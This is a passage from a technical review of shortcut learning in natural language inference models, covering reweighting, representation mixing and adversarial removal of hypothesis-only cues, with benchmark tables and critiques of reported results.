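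Although the interventions were secret, the test was only partly independent of the training data, because several teams guessed well enough to train on similar changes. The organisers doubt that such systems would cope with a new kind of change. The intervention scores above support this doubt, since training on perturbed data improved scores on definitions but made no difference on ordinary paraphrases and may have lowered scores on numerical contradictions.

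Untrained models also made errors with numbers. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues asked SOLAR about a trial with a 21-day treatment cycle, and it accepted the false statement that the cycle lasted 30 days. When they changed the number in the statement, it also accepted 28 and 31 days but rejected the other values they tried between 26 and 34. It seems to have treated any common month length as equivalent to a treatment cycle. When they changed the number in the trial report instead, it accepted the statement every time, even for nonsensical values. Two or three altered copies of a statement are unlikely to expose an error this specific.

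Later research on the dataset has turned to prompts and ordinary fine-tuning. Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out its reasoning for the training and development pairs. They kept only the cases where it reached the correct label, and trained four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on 500 of these explanations for each style of prompt. The best of the four reached a macro F1 of 0.73 on the original test statements, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini itself. (If the competition's F1 covers only entailment, its scores aren't directly comparable with these.)

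The researchers also tested the models on MedNLI and on a dataset for matching patients to trials, without training them on either. F1 improved in 24 of 32 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, by up to 20 points, and never fell by more than three. So 500 worked explanations, with no adversary, were enough for some transfer between clinical tasks. The study didn't use the altered statements, so it doesn't show whether these models also respond correctly when a statement's wording or numbers change.

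A second study from the same year shows why stable answers are a poor substitute for that test. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on new clinical pairs written from templates. One kind of pair describes a patient on a dangerous dose and states that the patient will benefit. The models averaged 25% on the pairs but 92% on direct questions about the medical facts involved, such as whether the dose is harmful. When asked the same question ten times, they gave answers that agreed with one another at a rate of 0.87. Their answers were stable but mostly wrong, like the answers to pair B in the four-pair example. Newer models have since replaced all six.

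## Later tests of learned weights on other shortcuts, tasks and noisy labels

In 2025, Korakakis and Vlachos, now with Adrian Weller, compared min-max training with eight other published methods and a new one of their own. They reproduced the ten-point gain on HANS but found no gain on a broader set of MNLI tests, and little on data from new domains. When they put wrong labels into the training data, min-max training did worse than ERM.

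Other researchers have since found that reweighting methods lose much of their advantage without out-of-distribution data for tuning, and that some newer language models with ordinary training score higher on HANS than BERT does with learned weights.

### A successor that mixes representations

The new method has no adversary. A very small BERT, trained with ERM, first sorts the training pairs: those it labels correctly count as easy, and those it gets wrong count as hard. Whenever an easy pair $x_i$ comes up in training, the method draws a hard pair $x_j$ with the same label and mixes their representations:

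$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\, h(x_i) + \lambda\, h(x_j), \qquad \lambda \text{ uniform between } 0 \text{ and } 0.5$$

Here h is the vector the learner computes for a pair just before classifying it. The learner has to predict the shared label from the mixture, and the hard pair makes up a quarter of that mixture on average. Hard pairs themselves are left unchanged. If both pairs are entailments, but the easy one has high word overlap and the hard one has low overlap, the mixture contains a weaker overlap signal, so the learner has to rely more on whatever else the pairs share.

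Two of the paper's three authors designed the min-max method, and the paper presents its successor. They have a reason to favour the new method, but they also know how to run the old one. The min-max method's HANS score of 72.4% is close to the 72.8% from 2023. All scores in the table are averages over five runs with BERT's base model. "Train twice" trains a model with ERM, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the model got wrong.

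| Method | MNLI | HANS | MNLI stress | Symmetric | FEVER stress | PAWS | QQP stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 63.5 |
| Min-max | 83.5 | 72.4 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 53.8 | 65.8 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 52.9 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts, small BERT | 83.8 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 53.2 | 65.7 |
| Train twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 65.5 |
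| Mixed representations | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 56.9 | 70.5 |

The min-max method's lead over older methods has almost disappeared. In 2023, it scored 4.9 points higher than product of experts on HANS with a small BERT, but that comparison used a score copied from an earlier paper. Here the lead is 0.6 points, so much of the original lead may have come from differences in set-up.

### No gain on the MNLI stress tests

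The stress tests follow a 2018 design by Naik and colleagues, who changed MNLI pairs in several ways. For instance, they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers word overlap, or "and false is not true", which adds a negation. Other changes introduce spelling errors or swap a word for its opposite. The added phrases don't change the correct label, so these tests measure whether a model's answer also stays the same.

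Min-max training scored 62.6% on the MNLI stress tests and ERM scored 62.9%. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the gap is not evidence of a difference. On the other two sets, min-max training gained 1.7 points for FEVER and 2.3 points for QQP. Judging by the reported standard deviations, the FEVER gain is about 1.5 standard errors and the QQP gain about 2.3, so only the QQP gain is reasonably unlikely to be due to chance.

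The same thing happened to every older method in the comparison. They gained between 7.3 and 10.1 points on HANS, while their scores on the MNLI stress tests changed by anything from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 0.2. A large improvement on HANS evidently does little to predict how a model will handle other changes to MNLI pairs, even those that involve overlap and negation. A model can learn to rely less on overlap and still make mistakes when a hypothesis ends with an irrelevant clause.

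Mixing representations raised scores on the MNLI stress tests by 3.6 points, so BERT's architecture doesn't prevent improvement on them. Only the method's designers have reported this result.

### New domains, toxic comments and reviews

GLUE-X is a collection of tests that pairs common training sets with test data from other sources. A model trains on one set, with no data from the new domain.

| Training set | Test data | ERM | Min-max | Mixed representations |
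|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | four sets of film and product reviews | 87.2 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| MNLI | mismatched MNLI, SNLI, SICK | 68.7 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | NewsQA | 77.1 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| RTE (entailment) | SciTail, HANS | 57.9 | 57.7 | 60.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | QQP, Twitter | 58.4 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | MRPC, Twitter | 66.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
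| Average | | 69.3 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The average gain of 0.6 points is smaller than the 1.4 points that Korakakis and Vlachos reported for models trained on SNLI. The 2025 paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between runs, so most of the differences could be noise.

Min-max training's gain vanished on RTE, which has only about 2,500 training pairs. It had done well on both SciTail and HANS with the much larger SNLI and MNLI training sets. The most likely reason is that such a small set contains hardly any useful exceptions to reweight. But mixing representations also needs hard pairs, and it gained 2.7 points on RTE, so the small set probably isn't the whole explanation.

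Min-max training helped more on toxic language. The researchers used two datasets: tweets labelled for abuse, and online comments labelled for toxicity (CivilComments). In both, words for particular groups of people can act as shortcuts. Accuracy on the minority examples, where the shortcut fails, rose from 35.6% to 56.8% on the tweets and from 63.5% to 68.4% on the comments. Average accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the tweets and 2.0 points on the comments. Group DRO did slightly better than min-max training on the minority examples in both datasets.

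On the Amazon review data, the model predicts ratings for reviewers it has never seen. The score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, which measures performance on reviewers whose ratings are hard to predict. Min-max training scored 52.9% and ERM 53.8%. All eight other published methods also scored below ERM. Reviewers differ in many ways at once, and examples that are hard for BERT need not resemble the writing of the reviewers with the lowest accuracy. Giving hard examples more weight seems to help when the same shortcut fails on them, as on the tweets and comments, but there is little reason to expect it to help otherwise.

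### Shortcut features in the learner's representations

A method can improve accuracy on HANS either by making the encoder stop representing word overlap or by making the final classifier stop treating overlap as a sign of entailment. To distinguish these, Korakakis and colleagues used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the learner's frozen representations whether a sentence pair has a given shortcut feature.

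Their measure, compression, counts how many bits are needed to send the probe's target labels to someone who already has the representations. The probe trains on a growing share of the examples and predicts the next portion, and confident correct predictions make the message shorter. If L is the total length in bits, n the number of examples and K the number of possible labels, then

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

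Sending the values of a yes-or-no feature for 1,000 pairs takes 1,000 bits without compression. A compression of 2.9 reduces this to 345 bits, and a compression of 3.5 reduces it to 286. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

| Method | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 62.4 |
| Min-max | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 72.4 |
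| Confidence regularisation | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 71.9 |
| Retraining the last layer | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 72.3 |
| CNC (contrastive learning) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Mixed representations | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 75.6 |

Min-max training made all three features easier to extract. The probe's accuracy also rose, from 86.9% to 89.1% for overlap. This makes sense because the method relies on exceptions, and the learner may need to represent overlap more precisely than before to distinguish high-overlap entailments from high-overlap non-entailments.

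The probe can detect overlap information but can't show whether the learner uses it. A classifier can ignore a feature that its input contains, and the HANS results show that the min-max learner follows overlap less often. The table also suggests that compression is only loosely connected to how much a model relies on overlap. Min-max training and contrastive learning reach the same HANS accuracy with compressions of 3.5 and 2.8. Retraining only the last layer gains 9.9 points on HANS, although its compression hardly differs from ERM's because the encoder is unchanged. To find out what a model uses, researchers would have to erase the overlap information from the representations and see which predictions change.

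If the encoder still represents overlap clearly, later fine-tuning on data where overlap predicts the label could quickly bring the shortcut back. Korakakis and colleagues did not test this. Their claim that mixing reduces shortcut features is also weaker than it looks, since 2.7 and 2.9 are within the variation between runs. The rows for product of experts and the train-twice method are identical, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error in the table.

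### Five per cent wrong labels

To measure how much annotation mistakes harm these methods, the researchers added 5% synthetic label noise to the training data.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.8 | 38.1 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| Min-max | 35.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 37.3 |
| Group DRO | 35.9 | 34.7 | 39.5 | 37.7 |
| Train twice | 36.9 | 33.4 | 38.9 | 36.4 |
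| Mixed representations | 64.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 61.3 |

Min-max training scores 6.7 points below ERM on MNLI, but ERM's own score is stranger. It fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, not far above the roughly 35% that a model would get by always predicting the most common label.

Random errors at this rate shouldn't do that. If 5% of the pairs receive one of the other two labels at random, the correct label still appears 95% of the time for any kind of pair, so it remains the best prediction. Even if a model imitated the errors by replacing 5% of its answers with another label at random, its accuracy would only drop from 84.9% to about 81%.

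The HANS and CivilComments scores are even harder to explain. Both tests have two labels, but ERM scored 38.1% on HANS and 44.3% on CivilComments, which is worse than random guessing.

Errors aimed at particular examples could be more harmful than random ones. Five per cent of MNLI is about 19,600 pairs, 75 times the number of exceptions to the overlap rule, so corrupting the right pairs could remove all evidence against the shortcut. But a model that always followed the overlap rule would still score 50% on HANS and do well on ordinary MNLI pairs. A much higher noise rate than the paper states, a mistake in matching labels to the model's outputs, or corrupted test labels might explain the scores. The cause is unknown because the paper doesn't describe how the noise was made or explain ERM's fall.

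The ranking still fits what the min-max objective rewards. In the 2023 experiments, the upper cluster of weights lay near 3.5 and the average weight was 2. If every mislabelled pair were in that cluster, the mislabelled 5% of pairs would have about 9% of the total weight. That would make the noise worse, but not nearly enough to explain a score of 35%. Min-max training is probably more sensitive to wrong labels than ERM, but these numbers are too odd to show by how much.

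### Choosing settings without out-of-distribution data

Every method in these comparisons has settings to choose, such as how strongly to reweight examples and when to stop training. Researchers have often chosen them by accuracy on HANS or similar data. This gives the methods information they wouldn't have in real use, where nobody knows in advance which shortcut will fail.

Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, reran seven methods with BERT and selected the training epoch by in-distribution accuracy alone. Four of the methods reweight the training data: confidence regularisation combined with self-debias, the train-twice method, group DRO with the labels as groups, and ReWeightCRT, which weights each label by its rarity. Of the other three, RISK removes redundant features, while EIIL and its extension BAI infer groups from the data and look for a classifier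 that works in all of them.

| Method | HANS | PAWS | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.2 | 36.7 | 58.5 |
| Confidence regularisation, self-debias | 63.7 | 31.0 | 59.7 |
| Train twice | 57.3 | 36.0 | 53.0 |
| Group DRO over labels | 57.7 | 34.6 | 62.1 |
| ReWeightCRT | 55.8 | 32.0 | 61.3 |
| RISK | 56.3 | 34.8 | 58.9 |
| EIIL | 61.5 | 31.0 | 56.2 |
| EIIL with BAI | 62.0 | 31.2 | 56.0 |

None of the seven methods beat ERM on PAWS, and only three gained more than three points on HANS. The two that balance the labels did well on Symmetric because FEVER's training set has twice as many supported claims as refuted ones while Symmetric has equal numbers, a difference unrelated to shortcuts.

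The train-twice method's gains may depend heavily on tuning. It gained 9.4 points on HANS and 18.7 on PAWS in the comparison by Korakakis and colleagues, who list it among the methods that need prior information about hard examples. With Honda and colleagues' procedure, it gained 2.1 points on HANS and lost 0.7 on PAWS. The two set-ups differ in other ways too. Even ERM, which is ordinary BERT training, scored 55.2% on HANS in one study and 62.4% in the other, so it is better to compare a method only with the baseline from the same paper.

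Honda and colleagues did not rerun the 2023 min-max method, but it probably depends on tuning as well. Enlarging the auxiliary network at first helped on HANS but hurt on MNLI, so someone who could see only the MNLI score would have picked too small a network.

Their own method moves the worst case from training to prediction. It trains several small classifiers, called experts, on top of one BERT encoder and encourages them to specialise in different inputs. At test time it picks the label whose lowest probability from any expert is highest:

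$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; \min_{k} \; p_k(y \mid x)$$

Suppose one expert relies on overlap and gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, while another gives 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. Their average favours entailment. The cautious rule takes the lowest probability for each label, which gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and chooses the label with the highest of these, neutral. With all settings chosen on in-distribution data, this rule reached 67.2% on HANS, 55.7% on PAWS and 61.8% on Symmetric. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.4% to 81.0% and on QQP from 91.4% to 83.8%, with large differences between runs. Since the rule only affects prediction, a user can switch it off for ordinary data.

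### Removing one shortcut can expose another

MNLI contains several shortcuts, and training against one may increase a model's errors on another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when this happens in a simple linear model that sums the evidence from a sentence pair's meaning and from each shortcut.

In an illustrative example, the meaning of a pair has a strength of 1.5, a cue based on hypothesis length has a strength of 3, and a word-overlap cue has a strength of 2. A cue's strength is added if it points to the correct label and subtracted if it misleads, and the model is right if the total is above zero.

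| Pair | Both cues in use | Length cue removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only overlap misleads | 1.5 + 3 − 2 = 2.5 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Only length misleads | 1.5 − 3 + 2 = 0.5 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Both mislead | 1.5 − 3 − 2 = −3.5 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 1.5 |

Removing the length cue makes the model get the first kind of pair wrong instead of right, because that cue had outweighed overlap. The worst total still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proved that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

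To test this on MNLI, Alavi had a language model rewrite training pairs in twelve ways that should preserve the label, such as lengthening the hypothesis, adding a negation or changing the style. A learned adversary chose the type of rewrite that changed BERT's predictions most. BERT trained on those rewrites, and the adversary then searched for another type. In every run, the adversary chose longer hypotheses first. Training on them lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 56.6%, but accuracy recovered as the adversary added more types and reached 62.3% with six.

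The initial drop matches the theory, but wrong labels may have contributed. A second NLI model's predictions differed from the labels of the lengthened hypotheses more often than from those of any other type of rewrite. An adversary that selects rewrites for the largest change in predictions will tend to pick ones that have accidentally changed the correct label, much as learned weights tend to be higher on mislabeled examples.

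The adversary's choices brought no benefit over training on all twelve types equally. With equal training for the same number of steps, BERT reached 63.3% on HANS using the same kind of loss and 64.7% using a simpler one. Alavi also ran the train-twice method with a fixed weight of 6, which scored 58.3%, slightly below ERM. It got more non-entailments right (33.8%, up from 20.0%) but lost as much on entailments, and MNLI accuracy fell by almost five points.

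An image experiment shows transfer more clearly because its shortcuts are known exactly. Alavi added eight visual cues to photographs of cats and dogs and trained a network to ignore four of them. On images where only some of the other four were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

Deleting the examples that support a shortcut can also lower accuracy. Korakakis and colleagues removed every MNLI entailment example with high overlap and every contradiction example with a negated hypothesis. BERT trained with ERM on the rest scored 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS, both below its scores with the full training set. After such a deletion, high overlap becomes a reliable sign that the label is not entailment, which is consistent with Gururangan and colleagues' warning about filtered data.

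### Language models after BERT

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which turn a text into vectors for a classifier. Most current language models generate text instead. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds. They trained the encoders on all of SNLI and three commercial generative models on 10,000 of its pairs, less than 2% of the set. The "hard" sets below are the six test sets on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored under 70%, including the three rounds of ANLI. The other five test sets include MNLI and SciTail.

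| Model | SNLI | Hard sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

The models score almost the same on SNLI, but the generative ones score 11 to 17 points higher than DeBERTa-large on the hard sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness.

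Part of the gap comes from the choice of tests. ANLI's examples had to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two, which puts encoders at a disadvantage. On the other three hard sets, the lead over DeBERTa-large shrinks to about 6.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8.6 for Command R, but stays near 13 for Gemini. On WANLI, one of those three, all four models are within two points of one another.

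Replacing BERT with a newer model can bring a larger gain than changing the training method. BERT reached about 72% on HANS with learned weights, while Alavi measured 77.3% for DeBERTa's base model with ERM. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which received no NLI training in that study, scored 82.2% and got 89% of the non-entailments right. PAWS has remained harder. Korakakis and colleagues measured 51.2% for T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained with ERM, which is below the score a model would get by never answering "paraphrase".

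Ordinary training on one dataset still teaches models patterns that fail elsewhere, even when the models start out much stronger than BERT. Min-max training was meant to solve this problem. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the hard sets and Gemini scored 76.9%. Fine-tuning on SNLI raised their SNLI scores by 7 and 10 points but lowered their hard-set scores by 5 and 11 points.

It is not known whether learned weights would reduce that loss, because the companies' fine-tuning services let users choose only the training data, not the loss function. Stacey and colleagues tried a rough equivalent of reweighting by replacing up to 500 training pairs per label with pairs that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had got wrong. Average accuracy fell from 59.6% to 59.4% on the hard sets and from 79.6% to 78.6% on the others. Accuracy changed more on some individual tests, rising by 6.7 points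 on a test of causes and effects and falling by 5.0 points on SciTail, where BERT had gained most from min-max training.

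## Adversarial classifiers against hypothesis-only cues

Reweighting changes how much each training pair counts, but it doesn't stop the model from encoding a shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues even found that word overlap and negation became easier to extract from the learner after min-max training. Adversarial classifiers act on the encoding itself. A small classifier is trained to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis alone, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

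An encoder trained on SNLI against one adversary scored slightly higher on most other NLI datasets, but a new classifier could still recover nearly all of the hypothesis-only cue from the encoder. Training against twenty adversaries hid more of the cue, but a classifier trained afterwards still reached 53% accuracy, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Removing the cue completely would probably harm the model, because the words that predict the label also carry the meaning of the hypothesis.

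### The objective and gradient reversal

The adversary must not receive any information about the premise, so the model has to encode the premise and hypothesis separately. BERT normally encodes them together, so the adversarial experiments used InferSent, an older model that turns each sentence into its own vector. Its NLI classifier receives both vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product.

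Write $e_h$ and $e_p$ for the encoded hypothesis and premise, c for the NLI classifier and a for the adversary. With parameters θ for each part, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta_e, \theta_c} \; \max_{\theta_a} \; \sum \Big[ (1-\lambda)\, \ell\big(c(e_h, e_p), y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, \ell\big(a(e_h), y\big) \Big]$$

The objective subtracts the adversary's loss, so the adversary raises the objective by predicting the label well. The encoder lowers the objective by reducing the NLI classifier's loss and increasing the adversary's, and λ sets the balance between the two.

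A perfect adversary's average loss would equal the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing $e_h$. With three equally common labels, this loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, and it reaches that value only if $e_h$ contains no information about the label. The inner step therefore measures how much information about the label $e_h$ contains. A real adversary is a small network that improves one step at a time, so it tends to underestimate that amount.

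Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to train both sides in a single backward pass. They wanted image features that look the same in two domains, such as synthetic and real pictures, and placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoding on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative constant, −κ. With learning rate μ, the updates are

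$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{NLI}}}{\partial \theta_e} - \kappa\, \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_e}\right), \qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu\, \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_a}$$

The adversary's own parameters get the ordinary gradient, because the reversal happens only after the gradient has passed through them.

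Suppose the gradients of the NLI loss and the adversary's loss with respect to one encoder parameter are −0.3 and −0.5, so raising the parameter would lower both losses. With κ = 1, the encoder receives −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so training lowers the parameter, even though this raises the NLI loss. With κ = 0.4, it receives −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so training raises the parameter, but more slowly than it would without the adversary.

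Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues brought this design to NLI in two papers from 2019. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* measures transfer to other datasets, and *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* examines what remains in the encoder. They arrived at the objective by asking how probable the premise P is, given the hypothesis H and the label, a question that nobody can answer from the hypothesis alone. By Bayes' rule,

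$$\ln p(P \mid y, H) = \ln p(y \mid P, H) - \ln p(y \mid H) + \ln p(P \mid H)$$

They treat the last term as a constant, which is a rough approximation for SNLI because its annotators wrote each hypothesis for a particular caption. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with or without the premise, the first two terms cancel. If the probability drops to 1/3 without the premise, they add up to 0.99.

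### Transfer from SNLI with one adversary

Belinkov and colleagues first tried the method on strings of letters. The premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter, but in the training data every entailed hypothesis also ends in "c". An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. The adversarial model scored 100%, but only with a strong adversary.

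They then trained InferSent on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets, using each dataset's development data to choose the adversary's strength. The table shows the change in accuracy for an ordinary range of strengths and for a higher range.

| Test set | No adversary | One adversary | One stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 52.48 | +6.51 | +6.20 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 38.50 | +1.99 | +3.08 |
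| SICK (compositional meaning) | 25.64 | +1.80 | +10.95 |
| MNLI mismatched | 47.57 | +1.67 | +0.62 |
| FN+ | 50.87 | +1.61 | +5.44 |
| MNLI matched | 45.86 | +1.38 | +0.26 |
| DPR | 49.86 | +1.10 | −0.45 |
| MPE (several premises) | 57.65 | +0.45 | +0.95 |
| JOCI (common sense) | 41.50 | +0.24 | −2.21 |
| AddOneRTE | 66.15 | 0.00 | +2.84 |
| SciTail | 58.14 | −0.47 | +2.68 |
| SNLI-hard | 68.02 | −1.75 | −4.21 |

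With an adversary of ordinary strength, nine sets improved, eight of them by less than two points, while accuracy on SNLI fell by 1.1 points on average. This partly fits the theory, since MNLI shares some of SNLI's cues and gained little, while SPR has very different ones and gained the most. But the largest gain with a stronger adversary, on SICK, only raised accuracy from 26% to 37%, and random guessing among three labels would give 33%.

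The drop in accuracy on SNLI-hard is a more serious problem, because a model that ignored the cues in hypotheses should do better on this filtered set. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the set may still contain cues. They also report a reviewer's suggestion that the encoder lost useful information about the hypothesis.

Their second method, which needs no separate adversary, pairs some hypotheses with a random premise, keeps the original label and reverses the gradient to the hypothesis encoder. This penalises the model for predicting that label. The method gained 31 points on SICK and 17 on AddOneRTE, but the version that did best on AddOneRTE lost almost 50 points on SNLI. A neutral pair usually stays neutral with a random premise, so the method can penalise correct predictions.

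### How the cue survives its adversary

Belinkov and colleagues tested whether the cue was gone by freezing the trained encoder and training a new hypothesis-only classifier on its output. The adversary had performed poorly, but the new classifier performed nearly as well as a hypothesis-only model trained without an adversary. The NLI model's predictions had also hardly changed. Among ten words that signal contradiction in SNLI, four became less strongly associated with contradiction predictions, three stayed the same and three became more strongly associated.

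Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had seen the same thing when they tried to hide the race of tweet authors. Their adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, which is chance level. A new classifier with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same tweets and 59.7% on unseen ones.

An adversary can fail to detect a cue that the encoder has only moved. Suppose the encoder stores a cue in the first of two coordinates, and the adversary learns to read that coordinate. If the encoder moves the cue to the second coordinate, the adversary's accuracy drops to chance even though the cue is still encoded. By the time the adversary has learned to read the second coordinate, the encoder can move the cue again. A classifier trained on a frozen encoder avoids this problem because the cue stays in the same place during training.

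A second difficulty is that even a perfect adversary would force the encoding to lose information that the NLI classifier needs. In SNLI, 88% of the hypotheses that contain "sleeping" are contradictions, such as "The dog is sleeping on the ground" for a premise about a dog running through the woods. The encoding reveals nothing about the label only if every encoding occurs with the three labels in the same proportions. Hypotheses about sleeping would then have to share encodings with hypotheses that are mostly entailed, perhaps ones containing "outdoors", and the NLI classifier could not distinguish a hypothesis that the dog is asleep from one that it is outdoors.

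The letter strings avoid this conflict because the "c" has no meaning of its own. In ordinary language, the same word is often both cue and content. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) makes the general point that no method can remove all of the unwanted information and keep all of the rest if the two are statistically dependent.

The cue is also easy to encode. Belinkov and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only classifier still reached 63% accuracy on the output of an encoder with random, untrained parameters. They suspect that the input word vectors, which adversarial training had left unchanged, carry much of the cue.

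### One to twenty adversaries

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, responded by adding adversaries. The encoder has to defeat all n of them at once, and the objective subtracts their average loss:

$$\min_{\theta_e, \theta_c} \; \max_{\theta_a} \; \sum \Big[ (1-\lambda)\, \ell\big(c(e_h, e_p), y\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(a_i(e_h), y\big) \Big]$$

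If the adversaries use different parts of the encoding, the cue can go undetected in fewer places. After training the encoder on SNLI, Stacey and colleagues froze it, trained 20 new linear classifiers on its output and recorded the best accuracy among them.

| Adversaries during training | Encoding of 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
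| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

The cue is harder to remove from larger encodings. A linear classifier for three labels depends on only two directions in the encoding, so 20 of them cover at most 40 of 2,048 directions at any one time. Twenty adversaries removed about two fifths of the cue from 2,048-dimensional encodings, while five removed about three quarters from 256-dimensional ones, measured by how far accuracy exceeded 34%. Over ten runs each, five adversaries did statistically significantly better than one at every size except 256.

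A single adversary could also remove more of the cue if λ was at least 0.9, but NLI accuracy then fell sharply. Stacey and colleagues concluded that the encoder was losing valuable information about the hypothesis. With 20 adversaries, NLI accuracy didn't fall even at the largest λ.

These results depend on the type of classifier used to detect the cue after training. When an encoder with 2,048-dimensional representations was trained against ten linear adversaries, a new linear classifier recovered 56%, but a three-layer classifier recovered 66%, as much as a linear classifier recovers when no adversary is used. Three-layer adversaries only partly solved this problem, since new three-layer classifiers still recovered 62% and new linear ones 61%. A three-layer network should be able to detect nearly anything a linear classifier can, so these adversaries apparently had the capacity to find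 the cue but failed to keep up with changes in the encoder.

Stacey and colleagues argue that an NLI model can't use a hypothesis-only cue if its final classifier is of a kind that can't relearn the cue. The cue would then not have to be removed completely, but even the linear classifiers still scored well above 34%.

They also tested transfer, again choosing settings on each target dataset's validation data. The last column shows a product-of-experts method by Mahabadi and colleagues, which uses a hypothesis-only model during training but doesn't try to remove hypothesis-only cues from the encoder.

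| Test set | No adversary | 1 adversary | 20 adversaries | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 30.4 | +10.3 | +13.5 | +9.2 |
| FN+ | 38.4 | +6.8 | +12.2 | +0.7 |
| SNLI-hard | 65.7 | +1.2 | +1.7 | +4.2 |
| SNLI | 83.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| Average of nine others | 50.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Average of all 13 | 51.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.2 |

The ensemble has the best overall average, but SPR and FN+ account for 80% of its gain. It reaches 43.9% and 50.6% on these datasets, below the 52.5% and 50.9% that Belinkov and colleagues' model reached without an adversary. Much of the gain may therefore come from an unusually weak baseline.

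Results on SNLI-hard are better evidence that removing the cue helps. Over ten runs, training with 20 adversaries produced a statistically significant gain of 1.6 points, while the 1.1-point gain with one adversary was not significant. Product of experts gained more than twice as much on SNLI-hard but lost 3.9 points on SNLI.

Adding adversaries can also make training unstable. Elazar and Goldberg couldn't train their main task with ten adversaries. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) trained their adversaries to learn different features from one another, which reduced bias further and made training more stable. They worked on protected attributes, such as those of a text's author, not on NLI.

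Newer methods for removing such attributes replace the adversary with a direct statistical measure of dependence. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, showed that non-linear classifiers could still partly recover attributes that earlier methods, including adversarial ones, were meant to remove. Their measure is zero only if the encoding and the attribute are independent, so it doesn't rely on defeating a particular classifier. It still can't distinguish a cue from content the task needs.

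### A fixed hypothesis-only model

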